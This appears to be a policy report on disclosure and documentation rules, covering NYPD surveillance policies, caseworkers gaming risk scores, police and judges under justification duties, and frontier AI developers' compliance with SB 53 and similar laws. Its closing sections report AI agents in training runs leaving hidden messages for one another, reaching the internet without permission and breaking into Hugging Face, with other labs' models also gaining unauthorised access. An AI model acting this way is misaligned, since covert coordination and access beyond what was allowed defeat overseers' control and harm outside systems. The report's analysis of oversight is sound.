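New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish policies on the use and impact of its surveillance technologies. The NYPD must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before using a new technology. In *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (NYC Department of Investigation, 2022), the city's inspector general for the police examined the first 36 policies.

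The inspector general's staff checked the policies for boilerplate and found none in the section on what each technology could do. But 94 percent of the policies had identical or nearly identical text on public access to data, 92 percent on security, 86 percent on unequal effects on protected groups and 64 percent on internal audits.

Some repetition is legitimate. If the same password rules protect every system, the same accurate paragraph can appear in all 36 policies. An inspector therefore has to check whether the underlying facts differ. For example, 33 policies stated that the technology had no known health and safety issues, but the NYPD had done no new research to find out, even though information on some devices, such as their federal classification for electromagnetic interference, was readily available.

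A copied error is stronger evidence that nobody checked the text. All 36 policies promised safeguards to "mitigate the risk of impartial and biased law enforcement", where "impartial" should presumably be "partial". An auditor can search hundreds of documents for errors like this in a few minutes.

Specific wording can also be wrong. The facial recognition policy referred to "an important federal government study" suggesting that human reviewers could correct the software's mistakes. When the inspector general's staff asked for the study, the NYPD pointed to one that explicitly excluded human performance from its scope. Finding the error required reading the study, because a search for repeated text would not have flagged that sentence.

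The act's drafters were partly responsible for the weak answers on unequal effects, because they asked for the effects of each *policy* on protected groups, not the effects of the technology. The NYPD took this literally, and 31 of the 36 policies offered little beyond a general commitment to impartial policing. The NYC Department of Investigation found that the policies largely complied with the act but were too vague to audit. The police could give better answers when asked the right question. In NYPD (2025), a reply to a later review, they agreed to add safety information and any unequal effects to their drone policy.

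### New tools described as old ones

The inspector general objected more firmly to how the NYPD decided which tools needed a policy. Digidog, a four-legged robot with cameras and microphones, had no policy of its own. The NYPD had placed it under a policy on "situational awareness cameras", which disclosed nothing about walking robots.

The NYPD argued that many tools work alike, that grouping them had helped it meet a 180-day deadline, and that officers would have fewer repetitive policies to memorise. These are reasonable grounds for grouping similar cameras in 2021, but the deadline can't explain why the NYPD called further technologies "enhancements" of existing ones when it announced them in April 2023, as reported by City & State (2023), a New York politics magazine. By the NYPD's reasoning, it could amend the old policies and skip the 90-day wait. The inspector general had already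 pointed out that the waiting period would mean almost nothing if the police could add any new tool to an existing group.

The NYPD did not always take this approach. It published a new draft policy when the mayor announced a trial of gun-detection scanners in the subway (City & State, 2024). An inspector could use that decision as a benchmark and ask why the department treated the scanners as new but not the other tools.

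An inspector needs a list of individual tools and what each can do to test such claims. The NYPD's internal list grouped some tools and left out their capabilities, so the inspector general could not check whether the groupings made sense. Purchase orders and training manuals would be a better source, because suppliers bill for each product and officers have to learn how it works.

### Adjusted inputs and stock reasons

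When a payment or duty begins at a particular score, adjustments like the caseworkers' inflation of foster children's ratings produce too many cases on one side of the threshold and too few on the other. This bunching shows that something happens at the threshold, but an auditor has to read the case files to learn what caused it.

Case files and scores often disagree for ordinary reasons. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) studied 2,000 child-welfare cases in Washington State in which caseworkers had both written notes and filled in a risk form. The form recorded no risk 31.5 percent of the time when the notes described an unsafe home, and at least moderate risk 45.4 percent of the time when the notes indicated no problem with a child's ability to protect themselves.

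Saxena and colleagues suggest several innocent reasons why a form and a caseworker's notes might not match. The form may not have suited the family's situation, the caseworker may have written the notes later from memory, or the risk may have changed during the investigation. A caseworker might also record that abuse took place while noting that a parent now protects the child. An auditor who treated every mismatch as manipulation would accuse many honest people. It is more useful to compare cases near a threshold with similar cases where no decision depends on the score.

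Many agencies require staff to record reasons for overrides, but published evidence on stock reasons is hard to find. Repetition alone is weak evidence of gaming, particularly if staff choose from a drop-down list, which produces identical wording by design. The auditor can compare a sample of reasons with the case files, or reorder the list for a randomly chosen half of the staff. If that group's most common reason changes from "family has support" to whatever now comes first, staff are picking the top item.

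### Searches by another force

San Francisco and Austin both banned their police from using facial recognition. MacMillan (2024) reported in the *Washington Post* that officers in both cities had asked other agencies to run searches for them anyway. San Francisco police made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match. Austin police received results from at least 13 searches by police in Leander, a nearby suburb, and some appear to have led to suspects.

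Not all 13 were clearly outsourced. Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times, but in at least seven other cases Leander police supplied results without a clear request. Austin's council had foreseen this problem and banned the use of "information obtained" from the technology as well as the technology itself. The Austin and San Francisco police departments both said that nobody had authorised the searches, and San Francisco's conceded that its officers' requests broke the city's law. These were breaches of a ban, but they are relevant to disclosure rules because officers used a route that left little trace in their own department's systems.

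The San Francisco cases, which breached a ban, came to light because a transparency requirement made the police report each year on their use of surveillance technology. The city imposed no consequences on the department. The Austin cases emerged from emails, some of which the newspaper got through public records requests.

*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes officers sending photographs to Project NOLA, a private group that runs facial recognition on a large camera network. The police department dismissed a complaint about this, arguing that the requests were not a "use" of the technology under the law. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the system, but emails he cites show requests continuing in November 2025, months after a supposed pause. Drafters can prevent this argument by defining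 "use" to include asking for a search, receiving its results and acting on them.

The definition helps little if the inspector can't see the logs. In 2022 many details of the NYPD's own facial recognition searches belonged to an outside body that ran the search portal. For a tool that searches social media, the NYPD kept no history of officers' activity and didn't know whether the supplier did. A rule should therefore require the force to obtain the logs from whoever runs the tool, and to record any search it runs for somebody else.

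### An illustrative audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A county's caseworkers complete 6,000 risk assessments a year, each with a score from 1 to 20. Under a new rule, a family that scores 15 or more must get a written notice explaining how the tool affected its case. Before the rule, the number of families at each score fell smoothly as scores rose. A year later, an auditor finds this pattern:

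| Score | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the trend | 400 | 360 | 325 | 290 | 260 | 230 |
| Actual | 400 | 360 | 470 | 150 | 260 | 230 |

There are 145 more families than expected at 14 and 140 fewer at 15. Chance would rarely move a count of 325 by more than about 35, so it is unlikely to explain these differences at the threshold.

The auditor then checks the software's log. In 110 cases, a caseworker saved a score of 15 or more and later edited it down to 14. In another 60, a caseworker got a score of 15 or more, closed the tool without saving, and saved a 14 for the same family within an hour. Checking only edits to saved forms would have missed those 60. In total, 170 changes were downward and only 25 were upward, and the net 145 accounts for the surplus of scores at 14.

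Some of the 170 changes may be good corrections. The auditor draws 60 of them at random, along with 60 changes from 12 to 11, where nothing depends on the score. Reviewers who don't know which group a file came from look for evidence that predates the change. They find none for 30 of the 60 changes at the threshold and none for six of the 60 others. Poor note-keeping therefore explains the missing evidence for about 10 percent of changes, which leaves another 40 percent of the 170, or about 68 changes, that probably had no proper basis. With samples this small, the true figure could plausibly be between 43 and 93.

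Even the good corrections distort the scores, probably because caseworkers look harder for errors when a score means extra work. The reviewers find clear support for 21 of the 60 changes at the threshold, which implies about 60 supported changes among all 170, yet staff made only 25 upward changes of any kind. The agency should let the supported corrections stand and check a sample of the scores of 14 for errors that nobody looked for.

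The auditor then compares the log with the notices. The software recorded 1,185 final scores of 15 or more, but the agency has copies of only 1,100 notices, so 85 are missing. Of those 1,100, 880 contain the same boilerplate paragraph, which cites "previous reports about the family". In a sample of 50 of these notices, ten went to families that had no previous reports. If that rate holds, the boilerplate gave about 176 families a false explanation, which is more than the number left uninformed because their scores were altered.

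Finally, the auditor checks where the 30 unsupported changes came from. Twenty-four came from one of the county's four offices, where a supervisor had advised staff to keep families below 15 if they could, saying the notice frightened parents and made them stop answering the door. Disciplining the caseworkers would not solve that problem, and the county should first find out whether the supervisor is right about the notice.

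## Finding out what staff resent and designing the rule accordingly

Staff who keep families' scores below a threshold may believe, like the supervisor in that example, that the notice frightens parents, or they may hate filling it in. The scores bunch in the same way in both cases. An agency can fix a frightening notice by rewriting it, but if staff resent the rule itself, the agency has to find out which part they resent. Even if a form takes only two minutes, they may resent something other than the time it takes.

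### Five sources of resentment

Extra work is the easiest source of resentment to measure. If 500 caseworkers each make 15 entries a week and each entry takes two minutes, the entries take 250 hours a week, or about six full-time jobs. Caseworkers will notice if the agency doesn't hire people to cover those hours.

Staff may mind being watched more than they mind typing up records. When an agency creates a record for a court or a patient, managers can read it too. Allegheny County's call screeners felt watched in this way when they overrode their tool.

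Staff also resent being blamed for a tool they didn't choose. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes how state officials hire software developers to design the risk scores that judges use before trial. The judge still answers for the decision. Similarly, an officer who signs an AI-drafted report vouches for what was written by software that the police chief bought.

Staff can also lose professional standing, because readers have less trust in people who say they used AI. The interviews about the UK's public records showed that police worry most about exposing their methods.

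An employer won't learn which of these matters by asking staff whether they like the rule. It can get a better answer by describing slightly different versions of the rule to randomly chosen groups and asking each group to rate its version from 1 to 7. These average ratings are invented:

| | Managers see names | Managers see only office totals |
|---|---|---|
| Staff type the entry | 3.0 | 4.6 |
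| Software fills in the entry | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Removing the names raises the rating by about 1.5 points, while automating the entry raises it by less than half a point, so this employer should address staff's concerns about surveillance before it spends money on software. Staff have to answer anonymously, preferably to a union or an outside researcher, because people who resent being watched are unlikely to say so under their own names.

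### Foot-dragging in police departments and courts

Much of the field research on resentment concerns predictive tools in policing and criminal justice. *Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) compared legal professionals with web journalists, whose managers also gave them algorithms to use. Both groups protected their usual way of working by dragging their feet, gaming the algorithms and openly criticizing them. Christin calls the resulting gap between an algorithm's intended and actual effects "decoupling." Many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores at all, according to *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford News, 2017).

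For *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020), Brayne and Christin did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, advocates described predictive algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgment. Officers and lawyers feared that the tools would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by dragging their feet and obscuring the data that the tools relied on.

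Advocates may have made this worse by saying that software would replace "gut feelings" with objectivity, which implies to a sergeant that twenty years on patrol count for less. Managers can easily make the same mistake with a disclosure rule by presenting it as a cure for careless staff.

Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the tools, while the legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin relate this difference to the police department's stricter hierarchy and closer oversight. If the same pattern holds for disclosure rules, judges and senior doctors who resent a rule will tend to leave the form blank, while people with a demanding supervisor will tend to fill it in badly. Counting completed forms would catch the blanks but miss the bad entries.

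Brayne and Christin also conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it. The caseworkers who inflated foster children's ratings are an example, because the software fixed the rate of pay but the caseworkers still chose the ratings.

Some staff ignore a tool without resenting it. Schwarting and Ulbricht, who studied how courts use COMPAS scores, found that the score was an ambiguous and redundant source of information for judges, who played down its relevance. A judge who has the defendant's full record may see no use for a number that summarises it. Attitudes also differ between people in the same job. Garrett and Monahan surveyed judges about risk assessment in sentencing and found their views quite divided, so a drafter who consults only two or three judges could get the wrong impression.

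Resistance can even protect the public when a tool is poor. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes judges who systematically departed from a tool's recommendations, which reduced both its potential harms and benefits.

All these studies concern resentment of the tools, not of transparency requirements. An officer who distrusts a crime forecast might welcome a document that lists its errors, but would probably object to recording a reason each time they ignored the forecast, because that record adds to the surveillance they already dislike. The studies therefore give more reason to expect resentment when staff must explain their own decisions than when they are given information about the tool.

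### New York officers who had to justify stops

A rule can work even if staff resent it. The best evidence that a documentation requirement can change how frontline staff act comes from a New York Police Department order that officers disliked.

Street stops in the city had grown to nearly 700,000 in 2011, and nearly 90 percent of stops between 2008 and 2012 led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers recorded each stop on a form with short fields and check boxes. They were also supposed to write the details in a notebook, but didn't have to hand the notes in. On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered them to photocopy the notes explaining each stop and give them to a supervisor after every shift. Officers probably didn't expect the order, because lawyers suing the city had asked the court for a written justification only the day before, after ten years of requests.

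*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) uses an interrupted time series, which here compares the trend just before the order with the trend just after it. The data cover about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. The hit rate, the share of these stops in which officers found a weapon, was about 3.5 percent before the order. It rose by 1 to 5 percentage points on the day of the order, depending on the statistical model.

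Officers made fewer weapon stops, but the number that produced a weapon did not measurably change. Estimates of the immediate fall range from about 31 to 121 stops a day, and five of the eight estimates are statistically significant. As an invented example, suppose a force makes 300 weapon stops a day and finds 10 weapons, a hit rate of 3.3 percent. If it drops 100 stops that would have found nothing, it still finds 10 weapons, and the hit rate rises to 5 percent.

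Mummolo tested several other explanations:

- Managers may simply have stopped demanding high numbers. But stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, and the hit rate had stayed about the same.
- Officers may have relabelled fruitless weapon stops as stops for other crimes. That would have increased the other categories and lowered the share of those stops that turned up a weapon. Stops fell in every category, and the share stayed near its earlier level.
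- Officers may have stopped reporting their failures. This is the hardest possibility to exclude. Officers in uniform run a greater risk if they hide a stop, because the person can identify them and complain. They made about 70 percent of the stops, and their results looked almost the same as everyone's.

Mummolo also interviewed six officers who had worked under the order. One remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now," and another thought supervisors were looking for a reason to penalise them. Six people can't represent a force of more than 30,000, and they did not all agree. But their accounts fit the figures. An officer who expects a supervisor to read the explanation has good reason to skip a stop that would be hard to explain.

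Officers already had to write the details down. The lawyers suing the city argued that audits of the notebooks, which began around 2008, had shown that officers often failed to do so. The 2013 order repeated this duty and added that a supervisor would receive the notes every day. We can't fully separate the effects of the two, but the case supports review by a supervisor much better than it supports paperwork alone.

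Mummolo found no evidence, however, that the order closed the racial gap in hit rates, and some evidence that hit rates improved most in areas with more white residents. Homicides did not jump, but police recovered fewer weapons in later years. The order may have contributed to that decline, but so may the city's defeat in the lawsuit and a change of mayor, which also make it impossible to know how long the order's own effect lasted.

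The order worked through fear of scrutiny, which Brayne and Christin found staff resented. A drafter may have to accept some resentment to get better conduct. In New York, officers' reluctance to make stops was useful because many of the stops should not have happened. But if nurses had to justify each use of a helpful sepsis tool, the same reluctance could harm patients. AI use is also easier to conceal. A street stop has a witness and often a camera, while pasting notes into a chatbot at home has neither. Mummolo likewise warns that work that generates no reports may be much harder to improve.

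### Kentucky judges and the pretrial score

Kentucky judges could already see defendants' risk scores before June 2011, when a state law required them to consider the scores. The law also recommended that judges release defendants with a low or moderate score without money bail, which is a sum a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial.

Accounts of Kentucky's law often say that judges must explain overrides. Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* describes judges as free to override the recommendation if they provided a reason. The main bail provision, Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), is narrower. Defendants who stay in jail earn a credit of $100 a day towards their bail, and the provision requires a written explanation only when a judge refuses release under that credit. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011)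 requires one when a judge refuses release on certain drug charges. Court rules or local habit may have required more, but Kentucky is at best a partial test of making people justify overrides.

Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges changed how they set bail and then drifted back towards their old habits. Pretrial release rose only slightly.

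According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by four, from 63 to 67 percent. The median judge released only 37 percent of these defendants without money bail. The report argues that states could get more from such reforms by changing how they select judges, which would change judges' incentives.

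New York's officers and Kentucky's judges faced different duties, so the two results don't show why one group responded more strongly. Supervision is a plausible reason, because a duty to give reasons probably weakens quickly when nobody reads them. Patrol officers handed their notes to a sergeant the same evening, but judges have no equivalent supervisor. An appeal court can review a judge's written order, though a defendant in jail on a minor charge may have neither the time nor the lawyer to request a review.

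### When a record protects the person who makes it

The Kentucky law did affect judges in one way that matters for resentment. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied the same change from 2011 to 2013 to test whether the recommendation itself influenced judges, apart from the prediction behind it. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not.

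Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 percent in low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. Albright estimated that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40 percent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. These increases are compatible with the small rise in releases because many defendants had already been able to pay bail.

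Leniency rose by about 15 percentage points even for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, for whom the score gave judges no new information. Because judges already knew the score, this suggests that the recommendations did more than inform them. Albright argues that the recommendation also reduced judges' exposure to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame whoever designed it.

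Some judges may instead have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted or, in drug cases, because release spared them from writing an order. Still, Albright's result makes it likely that professionals respond to changes in who gets blamed, and a transparency rule can change that too.

Staff therefore have reasons to welcome some disclosures. A caseworker may override a tool because of a recent event, knowing that the tool ignores such events. If the case later goes wrong, she has a better defence if she recorded that reason than if she left no explanation. A stored AI draft can show that a false detail came from the software, not the officer, although it will also show that the officer signed the report without correcting it.

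The protection depends on what the record includes. A log that shows only "override: yes" exposes the caseworker, because it records that she disagreed but not why. If the record also includes what the employer told her about the tool's faults, some of the responsibility moves to the managers who kept using it. Managers may then start to resent the rule, and they have more power than caseworkers to weaken it.

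### Comparing the design choices

Six choices affect how much staff resent a rule and how well it works. Support for these effects is uneven, and for most of the choices it comes from reasoning rather than direct evidence.

| Design choice | What speaks for it | What it may make worse | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line at the moment of decision | It takes little time and arrives when staff can use it | Staff may stop noticing it | Field evidence that a brief recommendation changed bail decisions; reasoning for disclosures |
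| Supervisor review | New York officers made fewer weak stops | The feeling of being watched | Field evidence from one police force |
| Automatic capture | Staff type less and can't forget | The feeling of being watched | Reasoning |
| Removing an old form | Total paperwork stays level | Someone may have needed the old form | Reasoning |
| Protection for candid reports | Honesty costs staff less | Careless staff may shelter behind it | Reasoning, with field evidence consistent with judges responding to blame |
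| Staff involvement in drafting | Staff know which questions don't fit the work | Staff may remove duties that help other people | Reasoning |

Kentucky's recommendation only indirectly supports using a short line. Judges there received a recommended action, whereas a disclosure only gives them information, so a line about a tool's error rate will probably have a smaller effect. Nobody in Kentucky or New York compared a short text with a long one. When staff have to write the line themselves, the rule should require one fact about the case, such as "father in jail since March," which takes seconds to write and which a reviewer can check against the file. A long document is still suitable for a purchasing committee.

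Reviewers can read a random sample of entries. If they read 5 percent, someone who makes a single mistake has a 5 percent chance of having it read, while someone who makes 20 false entries in a year has about a 64 percent chance of having at least one read (1 − 0.95²⁰). Sampling might influence staff less than New York's requirement that officers hand in notes on every stop, but it would also feel less like constant surveillance. At least some reviewers should come from outside the office, in case the local supervisor is encouraging staff to avoid the rule.

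Software that adds the AI notice for officers removes one source of resentment, the extra work, but creates another by logging who used it. If managers use the logs to rank officers by speed, officers have a reason to work outside the logged tool. The rule could let managers see names only when investigating a missing or false disclosure, and otherwise give them only office totals. Staff will more readily believe that managers are following this limit if another body controls access to the names.

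The New York order also added little work, because officers copied notes they were already supposed to write instead of composing a new account. Before adding a form, a drafter can list every existing form that collects the same fact and delete the duplicates on the day the new one starts. A promise to simplify later is worth much less to caseworkers, who have probably heard similar promises before.

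The rule must protect staff for disclosing AI use, but not for the conduct they disclose. It might provide that declaring AI use is not by itself a reason for discipline or a lower appraisal, but that an officer who signs a false statement remains fully responsible for it. Staff who have used unapproved tools also need a way to come forward. An agency could give them a month to name the tools they use without penalty, and would learn from their answers what its approved software lacks.

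One reason to involve staff in drafting is that they might have caught some known errors. If a few officers had tried to answer the questions in New York City's surveillance law, they might have noticed in an afternoon that one was about the effects of each policy instead of each technology. The group should include open critics of the rule, since supporters are less likely to look for its faults. But officers have an interest in dropping a question that mainly helps defendants, so defense lawyers should comment on the same draft. Similarly, families should comment on caseworkers' drafts, and patients on clinicians' drafts.

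Nobody has directly compared most of these choices in the field, but an agency with many offices could do so cheaply. It could introduce the new form everywhere but remove the old one in only half the offices, chosen at random, then compare how accurate the entries are, how long they take and how staff rate the rule. It should measure these at three months and again at two years, because an evaluation in Kentucky that stopped after three months would probably have missed the judges' return to their old habits.

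## Predicting how frontier AI developers will comply

Police departments and hospitals usually buy their AI tools, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, must disclose information about their own products. Their staff also know more about those products' faults than any regulator does. None of the research on officers, caseworkers and clinicians covers these staff, so predicting how developers will comply requires working out which findings depend on conditions that also exist inside an AI company.

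### The laws and their dates

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, a developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, review the framework every year, and publish changes within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and must not lie about the risks or its own compliance.

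A large developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summary is due every three months, but the clause, reproduced on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. It also gives a new state office the power to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Otherwise the two laws are similar, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes their requirements for frameworks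 and transparency reports as identical.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit and framework requirements take effect a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

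In the European Union, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. The European Commission says most of them signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission's enforcement powers, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarised, began in August 2026.

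| Law | Applies from | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same framework and model reports as California, incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General; new office can make rules |
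| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Disclosure statement, whistleblower duties, then framework and yearly audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Demands for documents and model access; fines up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

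SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and then holds the developer to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out the law, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. This checking is the weak point because the state often depends on the company's own staff for the facts.

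### Who does the frontline work

Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and decide which results deserve attention. Security and research engineers watch the systems that train and run models. The on-call engineer's job is most like that of a nurse answering an alert, because the engineer must decide quickly, perhaps at night, whether strange behaviour justifies stopping an expensive run.

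Other staff write the safety framework and the system cards, the long documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. A developer can put its SB 53 transparency report inside a system card, according to Goodwin (2025), so the researchers who draft that card may be doing legal compliance work. Lawyers decide whether an event meets the statute's definition of an incident.

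Each group has only some of the information, much like the child-welfare staff who couldn't say who ran their scoring tool. A developer's staff are far more expert, but even an expert engineer won't know what another team saw last month unless someone tells them.

### Which earlier findings should carry over

UK departments published few records of their AI tools until the government required them to, and then published dozens. This finding should carry over easily to frontier developers. There are few of them, so a missing framework is easy to notice, and they can afford staff to write one. Many had also published frameworks voluntarily before the law required them.

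Most New York employers that answered a survey about the city's hiring law said it did not cover them. AI developers can similarly decide that a reporting rule does not cover an incident, and outsiders are even less able to check that decision because the evidence is in the company's own logs. The same problem affects risk assessments. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that a company has a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments if it must report only when it assesses a risk and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments.

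The US regulator withdrew its labels for clinical AI partly because it believed clinicians rarely opened them. System cards should be read more, because their readers include journalists, rival researchers and watchdog groups with the time and skill to compare them. Developers' own staff may still leave safety documents unread. An engineer dealing with an alert has no more time to open a safety framework than a nurse has to open a model card, so any instruction the engineer needs at that moment has to be in the alert.

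Developers are more likely to make vague commitments than to use boilerplate. Expert readers would soon notice the same paragraph in every system card, and a developer that writes its own rules can more easily promise less. Skipping a test once may violate a framework that requires that specific test before every release, but almost nothing would violate a commitment to "appropriate testing".

Developers can hire more writers and lawyers than a police force can, so a shortage of staff is a poor excuse for a missing document. A lack of time is a better explanation for a missed warning, because hiring a compliance team does not give the engineer on call more time to think. Evaluators may also have to rush just before a release. According to Arnold and Llerena, this is part of why METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, has argued for reports at regular intervals.

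California's $1 million fine alone is unlikely to change developers' behavior much. A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in that amount in about 26 minutes, whereas the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. However, a finding of breach could also drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

Readers trust people less for admitting that they used AI, and a developer that admits to an incident may likewise attract investigators. Arnold and Llerena argue that voluntary disclosure exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than silent ones. The temptation to stay silent depends on the chance of being found out, which is high when a model breaks into another company's computers but much lower when it misbehaves only on the developer's own.

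New York police officers made fewer weak stops after they had to hand their notes to a supervisor each shift. Illinois's auditors will also review developers' documents, but only once a year. Staff are likely to take more care over documents they know the auditor will request than over decisions that nobody may ever review.

### Documents and complaints since January 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has the most detailed public record under SB 53, mainly because the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused it of breaking the law. Both complaints concern whether OpenAI did what its own documents promised, and neither is an official finding. Other developers may have complied better or worse.

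In the first complaint, the watchdog said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the special safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework called for when a model posed a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The company had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report for the same model, and a developer that explains a rule while applying it can choose the interpretation that suits the release.

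*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the second complaint. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers.

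OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

This complaint is stronger than the first because anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. A missing tier doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the assessment, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. For cyber risk, OpenAI can cite the rating under its older framework. Its defense is weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

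The two complaints fit the prediction that developers will publish documents and then argue about what they promised. They also support the prediction about readers, since outsiders found both alleged gaps by reading the documents closely. Neither complaint shows that frameworks are getting vaguer. The tiers in the May framework were a fairly precise commitment, so the watchdog could test it.

European compliance is harder to judge from outside. The Commission's AI Office has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since 2025, but the public doesn't see most of this. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" as its new powers took effect. Regular questions from specialists may improve a developer's practices more than a published document would, but outsiders can't tell whether that is happening.

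### Incident reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 has so far produced little public evidence about incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the bill text reproduced by Sidley, so nobody outside government can count them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the news site Mission Local. As with New York's hiring law, the lack of public evidence may mean either that developers are complying or that they are breaking the law.

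Developers have nevertheless disclosed serious events voluntarily. In July, OpenAI revealed that models in an internal test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these events triggered SB 53.

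OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed bad news about themselves, which is evidence that developers won't simply hide it. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures when the press was already looking for similar cases. These disclosures are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if it alone knew of an incident and no outsider had been harmed.

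Disclosure also led to legal demands on OpenAI. Fifteen states told the company to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. California's attorney general had also served a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A rival's lawyer might conclude that silence is safer, although a company that hid such an event and was caught would probably face worse consequences.

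Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. Illinois will add stronger duties on internal reporting in 2027. Staff at these companies are willing to criticise them, since more than 1,000 signed a letter calling for slower AI development. However, signing a general letter with many colleagues is much safer than reporting a mistake by one's own team.

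The investigations may change what staff write down. In a letter, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI for all materials about concerns, complaints or recommendations on extra safeguards for testing. An engineer who had put a warning in writing would welcome that request, but a manager who had ignored it would not, and might prefer to discuss future warnings by phone to avoid a written record.

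### One incident under two time limits

The Hugging Face incident shows where a report can stall. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. In May, AI agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in an internal service for storing software packages. They also used the service to reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. An internal team noticed examples of both in late May.

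On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The storage service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The response leaders did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and the evaluations resumed.

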